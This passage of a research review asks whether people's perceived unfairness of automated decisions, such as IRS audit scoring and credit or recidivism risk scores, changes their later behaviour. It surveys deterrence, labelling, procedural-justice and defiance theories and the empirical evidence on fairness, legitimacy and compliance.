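# Does Perceived Unfairness of Automated Decisions Change the Behaviour Those Systems Predict?

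## The question and the terms it needs

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or largely settles with a score or rule. Tax agencies use such systems to pick which returns to audit, courts to estimate who will reoffend, lenders to judge who will repay, and employers to guess who will do a job well. Many of these systems produce a risk score, a number that ranks people by how likely they are to do what the system predicts. The score need not be the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union, for instance, counts a credit agency's scoring as an automated decision if the lender who receives the score draws strongly on it.

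The decision subject, the person the system makes a decision about, often learns of the decision and may think it unfair. The question is whether this perception changes what the person does next, and therefore the behaviour the system predicts.

Suppose a low-paid worker in the United States files a tax return and claims the Earned Income Tax Credit, a wage subsidy that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pays through the tax system. The IRS compares her return with outside data and her earlier filings, finds a possible error and gives the return a risk score. Partly because of that score, it selects her for an audit by mail. A computer generates a letter, the CP 75, which gives her 30 days to send documents. The IRS holds her refund, in the words of its website, "until your audit is complete." She never replies, loses the credit and does not file a return the following spring.

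The worker is invented, but Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners*. They did the research as employees of the IRS or the US Treasury.

The audit may have alienated her. But she may also have learned from it that she had no right to the credit, or failed to find the school records that would prove her child lived with her. She may not have understood the letter, or may have moved house and never seen it. Guyton and colleagues say that their data show what people do after an audit but cannot separate their motives.

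### From the score to the record

Her story contains five links: score, treatment, perception, behaviour and recorded outcome.

The score is a number in an IRS computer. She never sees it, and the IRS does not publish the details of how it selects returns. She experiences the treatment, which includes the letter, the frozen refund and the request for a birth certificate. If the IRS disallows the credit, the treatment goes on for years, because she must attach an extra form the next time she claims, and the IRS bans some people from claiming for two or ten years. Two people with the same score can get quite different treatment.

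Perception is how she interprets all this, including how fair she thinks it is. Behaviour is what she then does. She might file a correct return, make another false claim, give up a credit that the law allows her, or stop filing. The recorded outcome is the official record of her behaviour, which may differ from what she did. If the post office cannot deliver the letter, or the taxpayer does not answer it, the IRS eventually disallows the whole credit, and the file shows a disallowed claim whether she was cheating or had changed address.

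The same chain runs through other settings.

| Link | Court | Lender | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Estimated chance of reoffending | Estimated chance of default | Predicted job performance |
| Treatment | Detention or strict supervision | Refusal or a higher interest rate | Rejection or close monitoring |
| Perception | Whether the defendant thinks the judge heard her side | Whether the borrower thinks the lender used the right facts | Whether the worker thinks the ranking reflects the work |
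| Behaviour | Offending or staying out of trouble | Repaying or not | Working well or badly |
| Recorded outcome | Arrest | Missed payment on a credit file | Supervisor's rating |

To answer the question in the title, a study must test whether perceiving a decision as unfair changes behaviour. How well a score picks out the right people is a separate question of accuracy, and how faithfully an arrest or a disallowed claim reflects what someone did is one of measurement. A study that compares the later claims of audited and unaudited taxpayers shows the effect of audits, but not whether perceived unfairness contributed to it.

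The direction of a change in behaviour also needs careful interpretation. The IRS score predicts whether a claim is faulty. A worker who stops claiming the credit makes no faulty claims, so she has improved by that measure, even if she was always entitled to the credit.

### Other ways a decision can change behaviour

A decision can change what people do even if no one feels wronged by it. Criminologists have argued about this the longest, because they want to know why some people offend more after punishment and others less.

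One route is material. Motz, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Does contact with the justice system deter or promote future delinquency?*, describe how people with a criminal record lose job offers, housing and college places, which makes crime look like the more workable option. For teenagers the loss may be social, as when parents ban a young person with a police record from the house. A refused loan or a withheld tax refund could work in a similar way, by leaving someone without the money for rent, whatever she thinks of the decision.

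Criminologists call an official mark such as "felon" or "high risk" a label. A label may also change behaviour by leading people to see themselves as it describes them and to act accordingly. Restivo and Lanier (2015), in *Measuring the Contextual Effects and Mitigating Factors of Labeling Theory*, treat self-concept as one possible link between an arrest and later delinquency, along with lower hopes for school and work and a shift towards delinquent friends.

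Fear of punishment has the opposite effect. Specific deterrence is the idea that someone who has been punished will avoid risking another penalty, and general deterrence is the idea that the threat alone restrains everyone else. An audited taxpayer may file more carefully next year because she now believes the IRS checks.

Closer watching can also change the record without changing the behaviour. *Labeling Effects of First Juvenile Arrests* (Liberman, Kirk and Kim, 2014) separates secondary deviance, which is further rule-breaking that a label causes, from secondary sanctioning, which is further official action that the person's own behaviour does not explain. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people on probation, 200 commit an offence and police catch a quarter of them, so the file contains 50 arrests. If a "high risk" flag leads police to watch the same people more closely and catch 40 per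 cent, the file contains 80 arrests, even though nobody has offended more.

In the tax case, behaviour may also change because people learn the rules from an audit or decide that the paperwork is not worth the money.

Perceived unfairness is therefore one of several routes by which a decision can change behaviour. It is central to the theory of why punishment sometimes backfires in Sherman's *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance* (1993), and has a smaller role in labelling theory. The routes can operate at the same time and in opposite directions.

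### Fairness as a statistic and as a judgement

In computer science, fairness usually means a property of a system's outputs. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, describe the most common version, group fairness, as some statistical measure being equal across groups. The measure might be accuracy or the false positive rate, which is the share of people the system flags among those who would not have done the predicted thing. Demographic parity means the system flags the same share of each group. Equalised odds means it flags the same share of true cases in each group and has the same false positive rate for each.

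These definitions can conflict because groups often differ in their base rate, the share of people who really do what the system predicts. For example, in two groups of 1,000 taxpayers, Group A files 200 faulty returns and Group B files 100. A system flags 70 per cent of the faulty returns and 10 per cent of the sound ones in both groups, so it meets equalised odds. But it flags 140 + 80 = 220 people in Group A and 70 + 90 = 160 in Group B, so it fails demographic parity. Tong and colleagues add that nobody knows the true base rates, only estimates from samples. In criminal justice the estimates come from arrests, so a gap between groups may partly reflect where the police patrol.

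Perceived unfairness is the decision subject's own judgement that the decision, or the way it was made, was unfair, whether or not the system would fail a statistical test of fairness. In the example, the system flags 170 people whose returns were sound. Equal error rates are unlikely to make them feel fairly treated, and most will never hear of the rates. Conversely, a system with unequal error rates can seem fair to an applicant it favours.

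In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) suggest that the gap arises because people judge a system mainly against their own mental model of it, meaning their idea of what facts it uses and how it reaches a result. That model may be incomplete or wrong. This is a hypothesis from a project at an early stage, but it fits the position of someone who has only a form letter to go on.

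### Procedural justice, legitimacy and compliance

A person can object to the outcome of a decision or to how the authority made it. Lindermayr and colleagues follow an established division between distributive justice (outcomes), procedural justice (process), and interactional justice (explanation and respectful treatment). Researchers who study police and courts tend to include explanation and respect in procedural justice. This wider definition suits automated decisions better, since the CP 75 notice may be the only contact the taxpayer ever has with the agency.

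In this wider sense, procedural justice is the fairness of how an authority makes a decision and treats the person, as distinct from the fairness of the outcome. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, name four elements. Voice is the chance to give your side before the authority decides. Neutrality means the authority applies consistent rules to relevant facts, without personal bias. Respect covers courtesy, dignity and regard for a person's rights. Trust, or trustworthy motives, is the sense that the decision maker is sincere and takes people's concerns into account. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, use much the same four for encounters with police officers.

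It isn't obvious how an automated decision scores on these. The audit letter gives the taxpayer some voice, since she can send documents, but no particular auditor handles her case. A fixed rule looks neutral, but she cannot check it because the IRS keeps it secret. Software has no motives, so she can only ask whether the agency that runs it means well.

Researchers use "procedural justice" both for how an authority acts and for how fair people think it is, which are separate steps in the causal chain. An agency can add an appeal stage without changing anyone's opinion of its fairness, because nobody notices the new stage. Tyler and Mentovich use the term for people's judgement. Training for police officers aims to change how they act, in the hope that people will then judge them to be fairer.

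Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to decide and that people ought to obey it. Tyler and Mentovich trace the idea to the sociologist Max Weber and split it into trust and confidence in the authority, and a felt obligation to obey it. Legitimacy is broader than a view about one decision, so a taxpayer can think her own audit unfair and still accept that the IRS has the right to conduct audits.

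Lawyers sometimes use "legitimacy" differently. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) ties the legitimacy of government agencies to administrative law, and so to giving reasons, public participation and review as well as accuracy. An agency could meet all these requirements and people could still believe it has no right to tell them what to do. Because this report is about behaviour, the relevant sense of legitimacy is the one based on what people believe.

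Compliance is doing what the rule or authority requires, such as filing a correct return or not reoffending, whether from fear or conviction. Tyler and Mentovich argue that compliance from conviction lasts better because it does not depend on anyone watching. Compliance differs from accepting a decision or cooperating with an inquiry. The worker who stops filing may be breaking the law if she is still required to file. Otherwise she is complying, though perhaps giving up money that Congress meant her to have.

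### What each kind of study can show

A risk score is designed to flag people who differ from those it passes over. If the flagged people later break more rules, the decision may have caused this, or they may have done so anyway. Researchers call this problem selection bias. To get around it, they need to estimate the counterfactual, which is what the same people would have done without the decision. Motz and colleagues, for example, compared twins when only one of them had been in trouble with the justice system.

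A survey alone does not supply a counterfactual. Researchers ask people how fair an authority is and how often they break its rules, then check whether the answers are correlated. For his book *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents and re-interviewed 804 of them a year later, which helps to show which came first. But a bad neighbourhood might both lower people's opinion of the police and draw them into crime, with neither causing the other. People also understate how often they break rules. Tyler and Mentovich recall that all 1,575 respondents said they had never shoplifted inexpensive items, and that the researchers then introduced a finer scale with options such as "almost never".

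In a vignette experiment, researchers write short fictional cases, vary one detail at random and ask for a reaction. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, gave 4,250 people in Germany three cases: an asylum seeker who wants to live near his sister, a mother applying for a daycare place, and a student applying for a master's course. Some participants read that a human had decided and others that a machine had. The reasons given ranged from none to an account of how the applicant's own facts led to the result. Because participants were assigned to versions at random, a difference in the fairness ratings must come from the wording or from chance. But the participants were rating a stranger's fictional case, and nobody observed what they would do if they were refused something themselves.

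In a randomised trial, people are actually treated differently, and the better trials also measure their actual behaviour. A police force might toss a coin to decide which drivers hear a more courteous script at a traffic stop. With enough drivers, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so a later difference between them is an effect of the script.

It is harder to tell whether *perceived fairness* caused the effect. Suppose the script raises drivers' fairness ratings by *a* points, each point changes later offending by *b*, and everything else about the script (for example, it takes longer and explains the penalties more clearly) changes offending by *c*. The total effect is then *ab* + *c*. The trial measures the total, and it also measures *a* if the researchers ask drivers how fair the stop was. The researchers can work out *b*, the number the title question is about,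 only if they assume that *c* is zero. Even a total of zero would not show that *b* is zero, because the effects of fear and resentment might cancel out.

In a natural experiment, chance or an arbitrary cutoff decides who receives a treatment, rather than a researcher. For example, if an agency audits everyone who scores 70 or more, people who score 69 and 70 are nearly identical, but only those at 70 are audited. Guyton and colleagues use variation in the number of returns reaching the IRS over the filing season, which is part of the reason the IRS audits some returns and not others with similar scores.

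Designs of this kind come closest to automated scoring as agencies practise it, with real money at stake and subjects who do not know they are being studied. Their results apply only to people whose treatment could have gone either way by chance. Guyton and colleagues had to leave out the highest scores because the IRS audits nearly all of those returns, which leaves too few unaudited ones for comparison. The data also usually come from the agency's own files, and tax records do not show how fair the taxpayer thought the letter was.

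## Theories of how people react to an authority's judgement

An audit might make a taxpayer more careful, or it might drive her away from the tax system. There are theories that predict each reaction. Most are older than automated scoring and were written with judges, police officers, parents and employers in mind.

### Deterrence

Deterrence theorists assume that people decide whether to break a rule by weighing the gain against the risk of punishment. Suppose a false claim would bring a taxpayer $1,000, and she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the IRS will catch her and charge her $3,000. The expected penalty is $150, so if she cares only about money she makes the claim. If an audit raises her estimate to 40 per cent, the expected penalty becomes $1,200 and she files correctly.

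The theory therefore predicts more compliance after a harsh decision. This depends on the person perceiving a risk of a penalty, regardless of whether she thinks the penalty is fair.

Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest influence on behaviour, followed by its speed and then its severity. He accepts that deterrence reduces crime but says the effect is usually weak. In MacCoun's 1993 study of drug laws, for example, differences in the perceived risk of an offence explained only about 5 per cent of the variance.

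Deterrence also depends on punishing the right people. If an agency penalises 40 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of honest filers, cheating raises the risk of being penalised by 35 percentage points. If it penalises 40 per cent of both, cheating adds no risk, so the threat gives no reason to be honest. Inaccurate decisions can thus reduce compliance among people who are only weighing the risks and feel no resentment.

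### Labelling

Labelling theorists expect punishment to backfire. Triplett and Upton (2015), in *Labeling Theory*, trace the idea through several earlier writers, including Frank Tannenbaum. In Tannenbaum's 1938 account of young offenders, a boy does something he thinks is fun but the adults around him think is bad. As the conflict goes on, they come to see the boy himself as bad, and parents keep their children away from him. He notices this, feels isolated and eventually sees himself as they do. Tannenbaum called this process the "dramatization of evil", in which the "person becomes the thing he is described as being" (quoted by Restivo and Lanier).

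Edwin Lemert's *Social Pathology* (1951) added the distinction between primary and secondary deviance. Primary deviance is the minor, temporary rule-breaking that almost everyone does at some point and can explain away as part of an ordinary life. In secondary deviance, a person takes up the role of rule-breaker "as a means of defense, attack, or adjustment" to the problems caused by other people's reactions. This can develop if he keeps breaking rules and others react more strongly, though the cycle can stop at any point. Lemert argued that by the time a person reaches secondary deviance, whatever first led him to break a rule matters less than how others have treated him since.

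Howard Becker, in *Outsiders* (1963), described a deviant career in three phases. Someone breaks a rule, perhaps without meaning to. An authority catches and labels him, and the label becomes what Becker called a master status, meaning people see "criminal" before they see "father" or "plumber". Finally he joins a group of others in the same position, who supply justifications for carrying on.

Becker also held that social groups create deviance by making rules and applying them to particular people, so deviance is not a quality of the act itself. Some people are therefore labelled deviant without having broken any rule, and many who have broken one are not labelled. A labelled person may also reject the judgement because he thinks his judges are incompetent or have no right to judge him.

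These accounts depend largely on how a person sees himself. Robert Sampson and John Laub argue in *A Life-Course Theory of Cumulative Disadvantage and the Stability of Delinquency* that a label can harm a person without changing his self-image. Employers turn away people with records, and many trade unions and licensing boards exclude them. Citing work from 1976, they report that an ex-offender could work as a barber without interference from the licensing agency in only four American states. With fewer ties to work and family, a person has less to lose by offending.

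Robert Sampson and John Laub analysed life histories that Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck had gathered on 500 delinquent boys. Those who spent longer locked up had less stable jobs as adults, even after allowing for earlier crime and drinking. Time in custody was only weakly related to later crime once job stability was taken into account. Sampson and Laub conclude that punishment might directly deter someone from crime but still increase it indirectly, by making his later employment less stable.

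Bruce Link's work on psychiatric patients falls between these positions. Triplett and Upton discuss it, as do Sampson and Laub. Link argued that people learn early in life that others look down on the mentally ill. A patient who receives the diagnosis then expects rejection, and this expectation alone can lead him to hide the diagnosis or withdraw from friends and colleagues. If he withdraws, he loses friendships, income and self-esteem, which makes another episode more likely.

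The main objection to labelling theory is that many people who are caught never offend again. Early labelling theorists had little to say about them, or about why people respond differently to the same label. The label may also carry no stigma where it is common. Paul Hirschfield interviewed 20 young people from very poor neighbourhoods, who averaged 5.7 arrests each. They told him that arrest was too ordinary to harm their reputations. However, *For Whom Do Sanctions Deter and Label?* (Morris and Piquero, 2013) found that arrest increased later delinquency among higher-risk youths but not among lower-risk ones.

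### Procedural justice

In labelling theory it makes little difference whether the authority reached its judgement fairly, but research on procedural justice focuses on that question. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, meaning control over what evidence is heard and how.

*Procedure* (LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, 1976) describes a series of experiments with students in the United States and Germany. In an earlier experiment, students most preferred to settle disputes by the adversary procedure, in which each side presents its own case and a third party decides, and least preferred bargaining. They seemed willing to give up control of the decision if they could keep control of the evidence. Students whom the evidence favoured were more willing to let the third party control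 both, while those it disfavoured wanted the third party to have less control. If the same holds for risk scores, the people a system flags will be the ones who most want to present their own evidence.

Thibaut and Walker set out a general theory in 1978. According to Sevier's *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (2019), they took the main aims of dispute resolution to be finding the truth and doing justice. They thought a neutral third party should control both the evidence and the decision when the dispute is about a fact, but that the parties should control the evidence when it is about who deserves what.

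In this account, people want a say because it helps them get a fair outcome. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed another reason in 1988. People belong to groups, such as a nation or a workplace, and judge from how a group's authorities treat them whether they are full members. The taxpayer learns that she counts when an official listens and is polite, and that she doesn't when he brushes her aside, even if he gets the decision right.

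The two accounts differ on whether a hearing has any value when it comes too late to affect the decision. If people want to speak only to influence the outcome, such a hearing is worthless to them, but if they want to know that the authority takes them seriously, it still has some value.

Tyler argues that fair treatment strengthens an authority's legitimacy and unfair treatment weakens it, which affects whether people feel obliged to obey. People who no longer feel obliged may still comply for fear of being caught, so the theory predicts that compliance will fall most where detection is unlikely. If Lind and Tyler are right that people judge their standing in a group by how its authorities treat them, compliance should also fall more among people who care about belonging to the group than among those who never expected its respect.

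### Defiance

Sherman wanted to explain why the same punishment makes some people offend less and others more. He drew on Tyler's idea that people respond to how legitimate a punishment seems, and on the criminologist John Braithwaite's distinction between two ways of shaming. Braithwaite expected shaming to reduce crime when a community condemns the act and then takes the offender back, and to increase it when the community condemns the offender and shuts him out.

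Sherman defined defiance as an increase in offending against the community that imposed the punishment, caused by what he called "a proud, shameless reaction" to it. The increase may be in how many people offend, how often, or how seriously. Four conditions must hold together:

- The offender thinks the punishment unfair.
- He feels that it stigmatises him.
- He has weak bonds to society, such as family and work.
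- He refuses to acknowledge the shame that the punishment makes him feel.

Disapproval produces shame because it threatens a person's ties to other people. If they acknowledge the shame, they can recognise the harm they did and avoid repeating it. If they deny it, they see the punishment as an attack and respond with anger, which may lead to further offending.

In Sherman's theory, perceived unfairness does not lead to defiance by itself. Bouffard and Piquero (2010), in *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending*, work out what the theory implies for people who all think their punishment unfair. Those with strong bonds should offend less if they accept the shame and should not change if they deny it. Those with weak bonds should offend the same amount or somewhat less if they accept the shame, and become defiant if they deny it.

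A study that averages over all these people could therefore find no effect even if the theory is right. If 100 people out of 1,000 each commit one more offence because they feel wronged, and another 100 each commit one fewer, the average does not change.

Bouffard and Piquero tested the theory on 212 men from Philadelphia who had all had contact with the police, and report "promising support", but the test has weaknesses. Interviewers asked the men about their first contact in a later follow-up, when further trouble might have changed how they remembered it. The researchers counted a man as denying shame if he said he had feared nothing afterwards, but a man who felt no shame could say the same. They also counted a second police contact as continued offending, so closer police attention alone could make a man look defiant.

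Braithwaite (2018) argues that defiance outweighs deterrence under most conditions, though he still sees a use for deterrence when other strategies have failed.

### Low expectations that come true

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) presents an economic model in which a harsh standard changes behaviour without anyone feeling wronged. Employers want to promote only workers with the right skill, but they can see only which group a worker belongs to and the result of an imperfect test. They promote everyone whose result reaches a cutoff, and they set a higher cutoff for a group when they expect less of it.

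Workers decide whether to learn the skill before they take the test. If the better job is worth ω to a worker and the cutoff is *s*, she learns the skill when her cost *c* satisfies

*c* ≤ ω × [*F*ᵤ(*s*) − *F*q(*s*)]

Here *F*ᵤ(*s*) is the chance that an unskilled worker falls short of the cutoff and *F*q(*s*) is the chance that a skilled worker does. The term in brackets is how much the skill improves a worker's chance of promotion. An employer's expectation is self-confirming when the share of workers who learn the skill equals the share the employer expected.

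Coate and Loury illustrate this with a test whose result can be a pass, a fail or unclear. In an invented example, the better job is worth 80 to every worker, and the cost of learning the skill is spread evenly across workers from 0 to 100. Among skilled workers, 25 per cent pass and the rest get an unclear result. Among unskilled workers, 75 per cent fail and the rest get an unclear result. An employer promotes a worker with an unclear result if that worker is more likely than not to be skilled.

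Suppose employers trust Group W and promote its members on an unclear result. Every skilled worker is then promoted, as are 25 per cent of unskilled workers. Learning the skill raises a worker's chance of promotion by 75 percentage points, which is worth 60, so 60 per cent of the group learn it. Of 1,000 workers, 450 skilled and 100 unskilled get unclear results, so the employers are right to promote them.

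Now suppose employers distrust Group B and insist on a clear pass. Only 25 per cent of skilled workers get the job, and no unskilled ones do. The skill is worth 20 to a worker, so 20 per cent learn it. Unclear results come from 150 skilled and 200 unskilled workers, so employers are right to refuse to hire these workers.

The two groups started out identical. The employers' beliefs are accurate, and a single employer who relaxed the cutoff would change nothing, because workers do not know in advance which employer they will meet. Only workers with costs between 20 and 60 change their behaviour. To do so, they need to know only what standard they face, and they might think it fair.

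A very low cutoff also removes workers' reason to learn, because unskilled workers get the job too. For this reason, Coate and Loury show, a rule requiring equal promotion rates can leave employers' low expectations in place or even make them worse.

### What the theories predict

The predictions below are for a decision that is harsh or seems unfair.

| Theory | Direction of change | Who changes most | What the person must perceive |
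|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | More compliance | People who had thought a penalty unlikely | The risk of a penalty |
| Labelling, through identity | Less compliance | People for whom the label is new and shameful | How others now see them |
| Labelling, through lost jobs and ties | Less compliance | People with few other opportunities | Nothing |
| Procedural justice | Less compliance, above all when nobody is checking | People who care about their standing with the authority's group | Unfair treatment |
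| Defiance | More, less or no change | Those with weak bonds who deny shame offend more | Unfairness and stigma |
| Coate and Loury | Less investment in skill, if the standard is already high | People for whom the skill was only just worth learning | The standard they face |

Only procedural justice and defiance theory require the person to feel unfairly treated.

### When the decider is a machine

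None of these theorists was writing about software, and most of the theories can support opposite predictions about it.

Deterrence looks like the simplest theory. A computer can raise the likelihood and speed of a penalty, the two things Tyler ranks highest, by checking every tax return against outside data and sending a letter within days. But people respond to the risk they perceive. If they cannot tell what triggers a penalty, or see honest neighbours penalised, they may conclude that honesty makes no difference.

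The effects of labelling depend largely on whether anyone sees the label. Sampson and Laub borrow the phrase "status degradation ceremony" for events such as a felony trial, where an authority publicly marks someone as a criminal. A risk score involves no ceremony, and the person may never learn of it. If she does, she can respond as Becker described and deny that a computer is competent to judge her. But she might also find its judgement harder to dismiss, because she cannot blame it on one hostile official. Whatever she thinks of the score, she may still lose jobs and loans because of it, and a score that reaches every lender could exclude her from more opportunities than a neighbourhood rumour would.

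The accounts of procedural justice differ more sharply about automated decisions. A machine has no grudges or favourites, so it has no personal motives for a taxpayer to resent. Thibaut and Walker recommend giving a neutral third party control of the whole process when the dispute is about facts, and a well-built system might serve as that third party. But people in their experiments valued control over the evidence, and a system that accepts only fixed answers on a form takes that control away. Such a system may also have got the facts wrong in a way that only the taxpayer could explain.

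Effects on standing are even harder to predict. A taxpayer might draw no conclusion about her standing from a form letter, because a computer has no opinion of her and sends the same letter to everyone. Or she might conclude that the agency chose to use a computer because it didn't think she was worth an official's time.

Defiance requires shame, and people usually feel shame in front of someone. If nobody seems to be judging the taxpayer, she may feel neither the shame that would make her more careful nor the humiliation that would make her angry, and the decision may have no effect. But Sherman's definition concerns a community that punishes, and she can still be angry with an agency that punishes by computer.

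In Coate and Loury's model, the outcome depends on how well the test works and how widely employers use it, not on whether the employer is a person or a program. If software cut the unclear results in the example to 10 per cent for skilled and unskilled workers alike, the skill would be worth 72 even under the strict standard, and 72 per cent of Group B would learn it, so employers could not sustain their low expectation of the group. But if every employer bought the same software, a worker whom it rated too low would have nowhere else to apply. If the score depended on things she could not change, such as her age at first arrest, learning the skill would not raise it, and she would have no reason to learn.

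## Surveys and vignette studies of fairness, legitimacy and obedience

Researchers have tested the procedural justice account mostly with surveys, which cover behaviour but deal almost entirely with human authorities. Many vignette experiments now compare human and machine decision makers, but they usually measure only perceived fairness.

### Tyler's Chicago study

In a 1984 telephone survey reported in *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyler (1990) asked Chicago respondents what they thought of the city's police and courts, how often they broke the law, and whether they had dealt with either authority in the past twelve months.

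He interviewed about half of them twice, so he could check whether people whose opinion of the authorities had fallen had also begun to break more rules. This is stronger evidence than a single survey. A hot temper may make a man both dislike the police and drive too fast, but it changes little from year to year, so it cannot easily explain why his driving got worse. A change in his circumstances, such as losing his job, still could.

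Tyler found that people who saw the authorities as legitimate obeyed the law more, and that people who thought the procedures were fair were more likely to see the authorities as legitimate. In *Obeying the Law in America* (2001), he ranks people's own sense of right and wrong as the strongest influence he measured on whether they obeyed, followed by legitimacy and, last, the perceived risk of punishment.

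Tyler also interviewed people who had appeared in Chicago's traffic court. Judges there commonly dismissed the case of anyone who turned up, assuming the trip was punishment enough. These drivers paid no fine and had no record, but Tyler consistently found them angry. They had wanted to present their evidence and hear a judge rule on it. A taxpayer whose audit stops without explanation might feel the same.

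Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, reports a similar pattern among 652 people who had recently dealt with the police or courts. How fair they thought the procedure was strongly influenced their satisfaction and their opinion of the authorities. For evidence about behaviour rather than attitudes after a particular encounter, Tyler cites a 1997 study by Raymond Paternoster and colleagues, in which people who felt that the police had treated them fairly were more likely to obey the law over the next six months.

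### How strong the links are

Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, pooled 64 studies covering more than 112,000 people and calculated the average correlation for each link in Tyler's account. They also calculated separate averages for the few longitudinal studies, which followed the same people over time. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together.

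| Link | All studies | Longitudinal studies |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness and legitimacy | .47 | .37 |
| Legitimacy and compliance | .14 | .23 |
| Perceived fairness and compliance | .10 | .06 |

People who think an authority is fair usually also think it is legitimate, but they are only slightly more likely to obey it. If perceived fairness and compliance both follow a bell curve and their correlation is .10, about 53 per cent of the half who feel more fairly treated are more law-abiding than the typical person, compared with 47 per cent of the other half. With a correlation of .47, the figures would be about 66 and 34 per cent.

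Paternoster's study fits this pattern. Walters and Bolger list it as a sample of 825 male suspects with a correlation of .08 between fairness and later compliance. The study closest to the audited worker's case covers 359 Australian tax offenders, with a correlation of .11. Across 27 national samples from the European Social Survey, the correlation ranged from −.07 in Ukraine to .15 in Spain.

Walters and Bolger also tested whether fairness affects compliance directly or only by making an authority seem more legitimate. Fairness predicted legitimacy at .455, and legitimacy predicted compliance at .115 among people who rated fairness equally. Multiplying the two gives .05 for the route through legitimacy. The direct route was also .05, so across all the studies each accounted for about half the link between fairness and compliance. In the longitudinal studies, the route through legitimacy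 was .07 and the direct route was practically zero.

If this is right, one unfair decision affects behaviour mainly when it lowers a person's opinion of the authority as a whole. A taxpayer who thinks her audit was unfair but still accepts the IRS's right to conduct audits would probably file her taxes much as before.

These numbers are small, but so are those for many single influences on crime. The perceived risk of punishment explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in MacCoun's drug study. By the same measure, the square of the correlation, perceived fairness explains about 1 per cent of the variation in compliance. Legitimacy explains 2 per cent across all the studies and 5 per cent in the longitudinal ones. Fairness therefore explains less than the fear of punishment it was supposed to improve on, while legitimacy explains about as much in the longitudinal studies. The comparison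 is rough because the studies cover different offences and use different questions.

Chan, Bradford and Stott's later and larger review, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice* (2023), covers 123 studies and about 201,000 people. It concerns the link between fairness and legitimacy, which was never in much doubt.

### Why the correlations may mislead

Even a strong correlation would not show what causes what. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, return to an objection they first published in 2017. They accept that people who feel fairly treated by the police also tend to obey the law, but argue that no one has shown that treating people more fairly makes them obey more.

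Breaking the law may lead people to see the police as unfair, rather than the other way round. A driver who speeds every day and collects several tickets may tell himself that the police are picking on him. Most surveys cannot rule this out because they ask about people's opinions and their recent offences at the same time, when the offences have already happened.

A third factor could also cause both the perceived unfairness and the repeat offending. Suppose the police have stopped 1,000 drivers, of whom 200 are impatient and 800 are patient. Among the impatient drivers, 60 per cent think the stop was unfair and 50 per cent speed again within a year. Among the patient drivers, 20 per cent think it was unfair and 10 per cent speed again. Suppose also that, within each group, drivers who think the stop was unfair are no more likely to speed again than the others.

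280 drivers think the stop was unfair, and 76 of them (27 per cent) speed again. Of the 720 who think it was fair, 104 (14 per cent) do. Drivers who think the stop was unfair are almost twice as likely to speed again, although that belief has no effect on anyone's driving. The correlation in this example is about .15, which is larger than the average Walters and Bolger found.

Researchers can control for impatience if they have measured it, but they cannot measure everything. Walters and Bolger suspect that legitimacy scales partly pick up a stable hostility to authority. In an earlier study by Walters of 1,142 young men with long histories of delinquency, belief in the authorities' legitimacy at 18 predicted perceived fairness at 19, but perceived fairness at 18 did not predict belief in their legitimacy at 19.

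*The Process-Based Model of Policing Revisited* (2025) reports a similar result for adults. The study surveyed 617 people three times, most of them in high-crime parts of Baltimore. It tested whether people who thought the police were fair in one round felt more obliged to obey them in the next, after adjusting for how obliged they already felt, and also tested the reverse. There was little sign that perceived fairness predicted later obligation, and some sign that obligation predicted later perceived fairness, but only between the second and third rounds. Neither this study nor Walters's measures the effect of a single encounter, which may fade long before the next interview.

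Trinkner et al. (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, used an experiment to test for reverse causation. They recruited almost 400 participants from a long-running study of teenagers in New Hampshire, who had answered questions about the police and their own delinquency an average of 31, 17 and 1 months earlier. The participants read a story about a boy called Edward, who asks a police officer for a permit to play music in a park. The officer always refuses, but the versions differ in whether he listens to Edward's reasons or cuts him off, and in whether the police always enforce the rule or a friend from another band has got a permit because his parents know an officer.

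What the officer did in the story had a large effect on how fair participants rated him, with standardised coefficients of about .48 for listening and .39 for impartiality. The coefficients for participants' earlier views of police legitimacy were effectively zero, between −.01 and .03. This is evidence against the idea that people see police behaviour mainly through their existing opinions, since those who already distrusted the police would then have rated the officer as less fair whatever he did.

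The results for past delinquency were less consistent. Teenagers who had reported more delinquency 31 months or 1 month before the experiment thought the officer was less fair (coefficients of −.13 and −.14), but delinquency reported 17 months before had no clear effect. Earlier views of legitimacy affected how legitimate the officer seemed. Trinkner et al. call these results mixed support for reverse causation, and note that some third factor might explain the results for delinquency.

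The experiment weakens one version of the objection, that fairness judgements merely reflect existing attitudes to the police. But the story states plainly whether the officer listened, whereas a driver at a real traffic stop has to interpret a tone of voice or a raised hand, and his opinion of the police may affect how he does so. Trinkner et al. acknowledge that the experiment did not test whether fairness leads to obedience. They also report that Tyler largely agreed with Nagin and Telep's 2017 criticism and pointed out how few experiments there were.

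By 2020, Nagin and Telep had new evidence, some of it encouraging. For example, training seemed to change police officers' attitudes, and community policing that included elements of procedural justice improved people's opinion of the police. Their conclusion about crime changed little. They especially doubted that fair treatment reduces crimes against people and property, which most people think are wrong whatever the law says. That leaves more room for an effect on duties such as filing a form on time, where people rely less on their own sense of right and wrong. They also argued that fair treatment has value even if it does not reduce crime.

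Thacher (2019), in *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, similarly concludes that three decades of research have convincingly shown an association between fairness and legitimacy, but sees little proof that deliberate efforts to treat people fairly will substantially improve cooperation with the police.

### Ratings of human and automated decisions

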